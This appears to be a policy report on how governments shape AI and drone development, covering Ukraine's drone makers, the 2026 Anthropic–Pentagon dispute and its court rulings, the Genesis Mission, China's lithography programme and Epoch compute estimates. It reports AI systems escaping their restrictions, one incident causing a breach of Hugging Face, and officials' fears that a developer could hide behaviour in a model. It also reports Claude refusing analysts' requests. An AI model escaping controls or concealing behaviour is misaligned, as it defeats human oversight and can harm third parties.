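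The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to apply. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the companies will work inside a protected system and cannot download the underlying data. Ukraine removes identifying details from the footage and delays its release to protect soldiers still in the field. Some footage has reached foreign firms by other routes. In June, Enabled Intelligence announced plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

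Ukraine bargains with companies over battlefield data they need to build a good product, whereas OSRD bargained over patents on what companies had already invented. Because camouflage and tactics keep changing, companies need new data even after they have trained a model, which strengthens Ukraine's position. Much of that advantage will fade if the fighting stops.

### Foreign suppliers and Starlink

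Officials say about 95 percent of the drones they buy are Ukrainian-made, but production depends heavily on motors, batteries, cameras and electronics from China. Ukraine also imported nearly 600,000 finished light drones from China in 2024. Domestic output was about 2 million, so these imports would make up more than a fifth of the total. The official percentage therefore probably leaves out drones that volunteers and military units buy themselves. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped deliveries, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data, partly because many of the goods arrive through Poland and other countries.

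Ukraine has depended even more on one American company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, for communications. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Fedorov publicly asked Musk for help. SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service within hours, terminals arrived within days, and Ukrainian units came to rely on them for messages and drone video. No government programme could have bought and installed a substitute nearly as fast.

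SpaceX also decided where and how Ukraine could use Starlink. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to turn it on there, and he refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had cut off a working connection, then corrected this. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

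Musk had a reasonable case for refusing, since a private citizen might well hesitate to join an attack on a nuclear power's fleet. But his decision shaped a military operation, and Ukraine had no legal power over an American company and no comparable alternative. In 2023 the US Defense Department began paying SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. A contract makes the terms of service firmer, but the company still controls the satellites. Early in 2026 that control helped Ukraine, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and shut out all others, including those Russian forces had been using on their drones.

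### Russia's response and the cost of variety

Russia relied more on central direction. It gave new equipment to elite drone units such as Rubikon, which the defence ministry had created, and sent them to the most important parts of the front. Its most effective answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which uses the old idea of control by cable. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, so it needs no radio link.

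Ukraine had fibre-optic drones in 2023, before Russia did, but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. In April 2025, Ukraine delivered its first new fibre-optic drones to the army. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russian developers probably chose cable to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Western experts had already questioned how well Russia's supposedly automated Lancet-3 drone could recognise objects.

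Hundreds of competing Ukrainian companies backed the more advanced technology too early, while a more centralised opponent got cruder fibre-optic drones into mass use. This does not show that central direction is faster in general. Fibre-optic drones are also expensive and clumsy, and reportedly miss as much as 80 percent of the time.

Ukraine's system has also been wasteful. Its drone forces use more than 250 models, with different parts, assembly methods and operating procedures. Yet the ministry approved another 413 unmanned aircraft in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). Some of that variety is useful experimentation, but each new model adds to the work of training pilots and stocking spares. Some of the start-ups that Brave1 funded never delivered a product, and its head, Andriy Hrytsenyuk,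 has discussed with dev.ua why it has to sue them. About 86 percent of the government's 2024 drone contracts by value went through classified procedures, which makes overpricing and bribery hard to detect. OSW mentions scandals that reportedly involved senior officials.

### New AI or new uses

The war has mainly sped up the use of AI that already existed. Ukrainian engineers retrained publicly available image-recognition models on combat footage. Skydio's tracking software began in 2014 as a way for consumer drones to follow athletes. The US military had been using AI to search drone video since 2017.

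Some of the work was new engineering. The Avengers team had to build its own software to identify Russian equipment in drone footage because no commercial product could do this in 2022. The distance at which drones recognise a target in combat has since grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. Without the war, armies would probably have taken several more years to put such software on thousands of cheap drones, though no peacetime programme offers a good comparison.

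None of this has done much for the most capable AI models. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets because the software has to run on a cheap chip that is destroyed when the drone explodes. Azhnyuk says his software is very different from the AI that runs in data centres. Frontier developers need far more training compute than Ukraine has, and millions of pictures of tanks and trenches would teach their models little beyond how to find such targets.

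## The US military and the AI companies, 2017 to 2026

The US military has few suppliers to choose from when it wants the most capable AI models, because only a few frontier developers can build them. Ukraine, by contrast, can drop a drone maker whose software disappoints it, because hundreds of others want the order. The US military's dealings with AI companies began in 2017 with image recognition for drone video. By 2026 they had led to threats, a ban and two conflicting court rulings.

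### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Defense Department created Project Maven to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video automatically, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google supplied software and technical help. The public learned of this in March 2018. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company should stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

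After Google left Maven, other companies took over, most prominently Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets. Several firms could supply good image recognition by then, so Google's departure probably delayed the department only slightly. Google also lost any say in how the military used the software. In February 2025 it dropped its promise not to work on weapons, and five months later it was one of four developers with a new Pentagon contract.

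### The contracts of July 2025

The other three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Little was known about the terms until the news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included "warfighting", automated decisions, logistics and intelligence.

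Like the OSRD's research contracts, these agreements described the goal broadly and called for development work rather than a finished product. All four provided for two-way information sharing, and the department expected the companies to influence how the armed forces used their models. The prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the department's classified networks, and further agreements for those networks followed in May 2026.

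The military also wanted models that would rarely refuse instructions. Developers train their commercial models to decline some requests, such as those that seem to involve violence, which can hinder intelligence analysts whose job is to read about violence. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI's updated contract called for a special model with "minimal refusal rates".

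OpenAI says that this wording came from an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporters to disregard that answer. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. But OpenAI itself says the department proposed it, so there is little doubt that the military wanted it.

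### Two limits and "any lawful use"

Anthropic was working with the military before its July contract. US defence and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024, and the Defense Department began using a special version called Claude Gov in March 2025. The fullest public account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

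The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The department accepted these terms for some time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July contract.

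In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department now insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two limits. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

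Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Anthropic's tests had not convinced the company that Claude could do such work reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers never considered. An analyst might need days to work out one person's habits, friends and religion from phone location records that an agency had lawfully bought, while a model could do it for millions of people. Each step might be legal, so a clause that permits every lawful use would permit this surveillance too. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

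### The threats and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department had other suppliers and would never let one hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

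The second threat assumed that a priority order can force a company to supply its product on terms it offers to nobody, which is an unsettled question. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. A government lawyer could answer that Claude could be both, because its value made it dangerous to depend on while someone else controlled the terms.

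Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that needed time to replace it up to six months. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred contractors from using Claude even for non-military work, such as an aircraft maker writing job advertisements.

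Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cancelled or blocked access to Anthropic's models, and one of the company's partners switched to a rival model to serve the US drug regulator. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most it could have earned under the July contract. Most of the government's power to hurt the company therefore came from its influence over other customers rather than from its own purchases.

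OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked Anthropic memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". When several companies refused the National Defense Research Committee's patent terms in 1940, the government wrote new ones because it needed those particular companies, whereas in 2026 it had other developers ready to sign.

Even so, talks with Anthropic continued. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

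### The government's case

The government's main argument was that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. Laws and elected officials already limit how the armed forces may use force or watch citizens, and voters can remove those officials. A supplier that adds its own limits gives that decision to an executive whom nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On surveillance, one could add that Congress should close any gaps in the law, rather than a company whose terms may change with its management.

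The department also argued that commanders have to know what their tools will do. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the government, cites court records of Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. An officer who cannot predict when the software will refuse has to plan as if it might fail at any time.

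Michael gave two further reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He said its leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to one of the department's software suppliers. He warned that Anthropic could hide unwanted behaviour in the model, or disable it during a war, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers.

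Anthropic answered several of these points. One well-known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation Michael mentioned. Anthropic also showed, and no one disputed, that it could not see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the department had it. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

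These answers resolve the concern that Anthropic might turn Claude off in the middle of a battle, but they do less to resolve the concern about the next version. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, and it decides how. The department tests each model before approving it, and Judge Lin noted that the department had never explained why those tests were inadequate. Tests should catch common refusals but might miss a rare one that matters only in an unusual operation.

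### Two laws, two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. This is why one court could rule for the company and another for the government within a month.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
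| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: judge suspends the measures | 8 April 2026: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin found on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied in part on the timing and on the officials' own words. Anthropic's limits had been in place since the military first used Claude, and officials had praised its work, but nobody in the department mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" in his announcement.

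The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the department acted only when the company rejected the contract. Judge Lin was not persuaded. She reasoned that if the contract had been the problem, the department could have changed suppliers, which everyone agreed it was free to do. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, that it did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

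The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, it declined to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

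In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national-security work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. They relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They also rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the department had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms.

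Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report, says she did not consider a supplier that openly enforces its own limits the sort of danger for which Congress allowed a blacklist. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic added that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially any contractor. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. Almost every software company does these things. The department would still have to find a national security risk before excluding anyone, but this case suggests that a disagreement over terms may be enough.

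The two courts disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Judge Lin reviewed an order to all agencies and a ban on nearly all business with military contractors. A wish to punish explains measures that broad better than a wish for reliable software does. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a dispute over contract terms could explain by itself. The government had a strong case for not buying Claude, and neither court questioned its right to refuse, but it had a much weaker case for treating an openly stated restriction as a form of sabotage.

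### The position in November 2026

The August ruling did not restore the Pentagon's use of Claude, because the second designation remained in force. That designation bars military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the dispute raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

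That day, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development, which make up much of military suppliers' work. Both restrictions are broader than the two limits in Judge Lin's account, although a ban on autonomous weapons could affect some battlefield management and some weapons development. When asked whether the department still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

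Other parts of the government were more willing to work with the company. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Senior White House officials discussed it with Amodei that month, and news reports cited by Judge Lin described its use at NASA and at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. In May Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Its rare skill made it harder for the government to give up than a general-purpose model, of which there were several.

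### Softer means of control

Officials also have milder ways than the designation to influence AI companies, such as having the government become a shareholder. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American producer of rare-earth metals, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output for ten years. In August the government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received.

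The Intel stake gives the US government a share of any gains but little formal power. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. Its influence is more likely to be informal, since managers may hesitate to anger a large shareholder that also writes export rules and buys chips.

Similar stakes in AI developers have been discussed, but they would cost much more. Published estimates of Anthropic's value vary widely. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* puts it at about $1.5 trillion at the price of the share offer. At that value, a 10 percent stake would cost $150 billion, 17 times what the government paid for its share of Intel. The government could hardly find that much in unspent grants, so it would need money from Congress or something else to trade, such as access to federal land, power or data.

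Press reports have also described a discussion of using the Defense Production Act in connection with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. The Pentagon denied this, so the reports are weak evidence of what officials intended. It is also unclear what the act would have added, since its priority powers apply to a company's products, not to the person who runs it. Huang already advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and may influence the government at least as much as it influences him.

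On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). It followed several incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their restrictions, one of which led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

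Such an accord requires little of the government and leaves the companies in charge. It could still become partly enforceable later, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that publicly promised an outside audit and then avoided one might face a case even without a new AI law.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. It is a task force for coordinating policy, not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its leaders include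 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

Clayton has rejected a pause in developing advanced models. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he called the technology "a national security issue" and compared his approach to the early regulation of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The force has no announced budget for chips or research, so its effect on the speed of AI development will depend mainly on whether it persuades the government to leave companies alone or to help them.

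### Faster adoption

The military has begun to use frontier models quickly. The July 2025 contracts paid for prototypes, and ten months later the department was making agreements for its classified networks. US forces had already used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report summarised by Adevărul. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

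It is harder to show that the contracts caused this. The department was using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms about four months before it signed its own agreement with Anthropic. Some of the slowest steps were also the government's own. No contract could shorten the 18 months of vetting Anthropic had already been through, though a wartime government might decide to vet less. The 2025 contracts helped most clearly by paying four companies at once to adapt their models to military work, which gave the department alternatives when it fell out with one of them.

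The use of a model in a war does not show that it made the war effort faster or better. A fair test would compare how long similar staff take to plan similar operations with and without the model, and how many mistakes each group makes. No such comparison is public for Iran or Venezuela. Both operations would have gone ahead without Claude, and the military had already been using other targeting software for years.

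The dispute slowed adoption in places. Agencies that had paid for Claude had to find substitutes, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it from their systems. Trade groups told the court that contractors had stopped work, frozen partnerships and begun to redesign products that included Claude. Some of this disruption may be temporary, and the department gained suppliers who accept its terms, which could prevent later disputes. But other developers might conclude that a military contract puts the rest of their business at risk, as the trade groups warned.

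### Faster capability growth

There is almost no evidence that military contracts have made the models themselves improve faster. The 2025 agreements paid companies to adapt models they had built or were building for other customers. Larger public efforts, such as the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, are separate from these contracts.

The sums are also small. The four developers could together earn at most $800 million over two years. Adevărul reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share offer alone, about 400 times the most that its Pentagon contract could have paid. In the 1960s the Air Force and NASA bought nearly all the chips that companies could make, so their orders paid for better factories. The military is only one of many customers for frontier developers, which also sell to businesses and consumers.

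Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The timing is only a rough test of how much Anthropic depended on the Pentagon, but it shows that the department's money and goodwill were not necessary for a model that the government itself wanted. Losing military customers may still have had an effect, since most of the work on the model must have come before the ban.

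The military could still speed up research in ways that contract values don't measure. Its staff bring difficult problems and can tell developers where a model fails, much as Ukrainian soldiers do for drone makers. The information-sharing clauses in the 2025 contracts allow this. However, secrecy limits what companies can learn. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude Gov, so it could not study those exchanges to improve its next model.

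## How much a national AI project could speed up AI

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies were too small to change how fast the models improve, but some people in Washington want the government to do far more. In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" (Berg and Ho, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, 2025). The programme would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The United States has not started one. Two existing programmes, one American and one Chinese, have been compared to the Manhattan Project, but neither trains frontier models.

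### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Doubling in ten years would take growth of about 7 percent a year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the programme's director, Darío Gil, applies this goal to the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year.

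The Genesis Mission combines a list of problems, initially 26, such as fusion energy and nuclear clean-up, with a shared online platform where researchers can use AI models, government data and supercomputers. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and urged the Department of Energy to choose fewer problems and set measurable targets. Instead, the programme expanded in July 2026, when more than 15 agencies joined and the list gained problems ranging from childhood cancer to the design of weapon components, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

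The $5 billion in that title may not all be new money. The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and IFP found that most of the first $600 million or so came from budgets the Energy Department already had. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work related to the mission.

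The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the first to sign agreements. Partners' pledges grew from just over $800 million in July 2026 to $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time and access to models rather than cash, and spare computing time may cost a company much less to provide than its list price. Research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, on terms similar to those electronics companies won from OSRD.

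By November 2026 the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. The largest of the July awards was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The department also demonstrated the platform that month, but only in a pre-recorded video. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that another 12 projects later received $159 million.

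Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that generates variations of existing code, to improve scientific programs on the Frontier supercomputer. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, the computer scientist Oscar Hernandez says that work that could take months or even years took "something like days". This early result is the laboratory's own estimate, and experts still have to test the code before anyone can rely on it.

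The Genesis Mission mainly speeds up the use of AI in science. Gil says in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people overlook that it is "AI for something". The platform gives scientists access to models that companies have already built. A few projects might eventually help AI itself. For example, one at Fermilab, a physics laboratory, aims to cut chip design from months to minutes, though its chips are for extreme cold and radiation, not for data centres.

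### China's chip-making machines

China's programme concerns training compute, specifically the lithography machines that use light to print chip circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can make some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips.

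Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Two people familiar with the project said the machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

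The Chinese state runs the programme, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Recruits from ASML work under false names, and Huawei keeps its teams isolated from one another. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. China's wider drive to hire chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

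ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China gets working chips in 2030, it will have taken about five years from its prototype. This comparison overstates the programme's speed, because a few working chips would come well before mass production. China also knew from the start that such a machine was possible, and it hired people who had built one. The Soviet bomb programme had similar advantages, so state money and direction explain only part of the time saved.

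Later news suggests that the programme still has far to go. In September 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China was still developing EUV machines and gave no date for them, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He added that the country could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand, including demand for Huawei's AI chips. In October a Chinese company exhibited an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of it was domestic, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026). But a light source is only one part of the machine, and Reuters' sources had named the optics as the main difficulty.

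Optics are also a problem for DUV lithography, the older technology. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding and coordinating China's lithography suppliers. Their most advanced DUV machine, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is testing, uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

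ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says China is 10 to 15 years behind in EUV lithography, according to ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, because ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China and he is arguing against tighter export controls. China also seems unable to use ASML's own machines instead. The company lists 314 working EUV machines, none of them in mainland China, according to ifeng's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). Even if the programme succeeds, it will help China catch up on chips around 2030 or later, but would not by itself make the best AI models arrive sooner.

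### Epoch's estimate of two years

In a July 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated how much a full national AI project could increase training compute. They assumed that the US government would pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They also assumed political support, and they were not recommending or predicting such a project.

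The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which was about $122 billion in 2025. Apollo peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculated how much computing the larger sum would buy if the government spent it every year for three years:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the money that goes on hardware |
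| 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² | Three years of purchases, with 30 percent more computing per dollar each year |
| 2.2×10¹⁰ | Operations per second from one dollar's worth of chips |
| 8.64 million | Seconds in a training run of 100 days |
| 0.4 | Share of the chips' capacity that training actually uses |
| 2 | Gain from using less precise arithmetic |

As a check, Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales. The projection implied that the United States would have computing power equal to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. That figure looks a little high. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at that rate 27 million of them would manage about 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP under the other assumptions in the table. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is therefore reasonable. It is 500 times the computing used to train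 xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run at the time, and nearly 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4.

The check based on Nvidia's sales counts only chips that American companies would buy anyway, at an average of $230 billion a year. Most of the estimated gain therefore comes from pooling those chips under one organisation, and little of it depends on public money.

Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. They think the project could get this from 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027. But they seem to assume that chips working at 40 percent of their capacity draw only 40 percent of their full power, and chips that are waiting for data still use a good deal of electricity. At full power, the chips would need 18.5 GW (7.4 ÷ 0.4), about twice the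 planned gas capacity. The true figure is probably between 7.4 and 18.5 GW.

The Defense Production Act no longer allows the government to requisition power plants, contrary to what Berg and Ho write. Priority ratings under the act could still speed up the project's orders for turbines and transformers.

The gain of two years depends on how fast training runs would have grown without a project. If they grow fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase takes

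ln 500 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 4.5 years

Grok 3 appeared in early 2025, so companies would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029. A project that reached it by the end of 2027 would be a little under two years ahead. At fivefold annual growth, Epoch AI's rate for recent training runs, companies would get there around the end of 2028, and the project would be only about one year ahead.

Berg and Ho attribute about a year of the gain just to pooling the country's AI chips. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it had before, an increase that would take 12 to 14 months if computing grew fourfold each year. To achieve the rest of the gain, the project would need to get enough power and use a much larger share of its chips for a single training run than companies do.

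### The same sum with 2026 figures

Private spending has since passed both historical programmes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to the Financial Times. The table compares this with Berg and Ho's figures, using the GDP they imply, about $30.5 trillion. Some of the $725 billion will go on warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad, so the last row includes only half of it.

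| Spending | Annual amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Apollo at its peak | $244 billion | 0.8 percent |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4 percent |
| Half of those plans | $363 billion | 1.2 percent |

An Apollo-sized budget would now add about a third to what the four companies spend. At fourfold annual growth, a project that multiplies computing by m gains

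ln m ÷ ln 4 years

If the state's money increases the companies' $725 billion of spending by a third, the project gains about two and a half months. If only half the companies' spending counts, the same money is a two-thirds increase and gains four and a half months. A Manhattan Project-sized budget added to the full $725 billion gains about six weeks.

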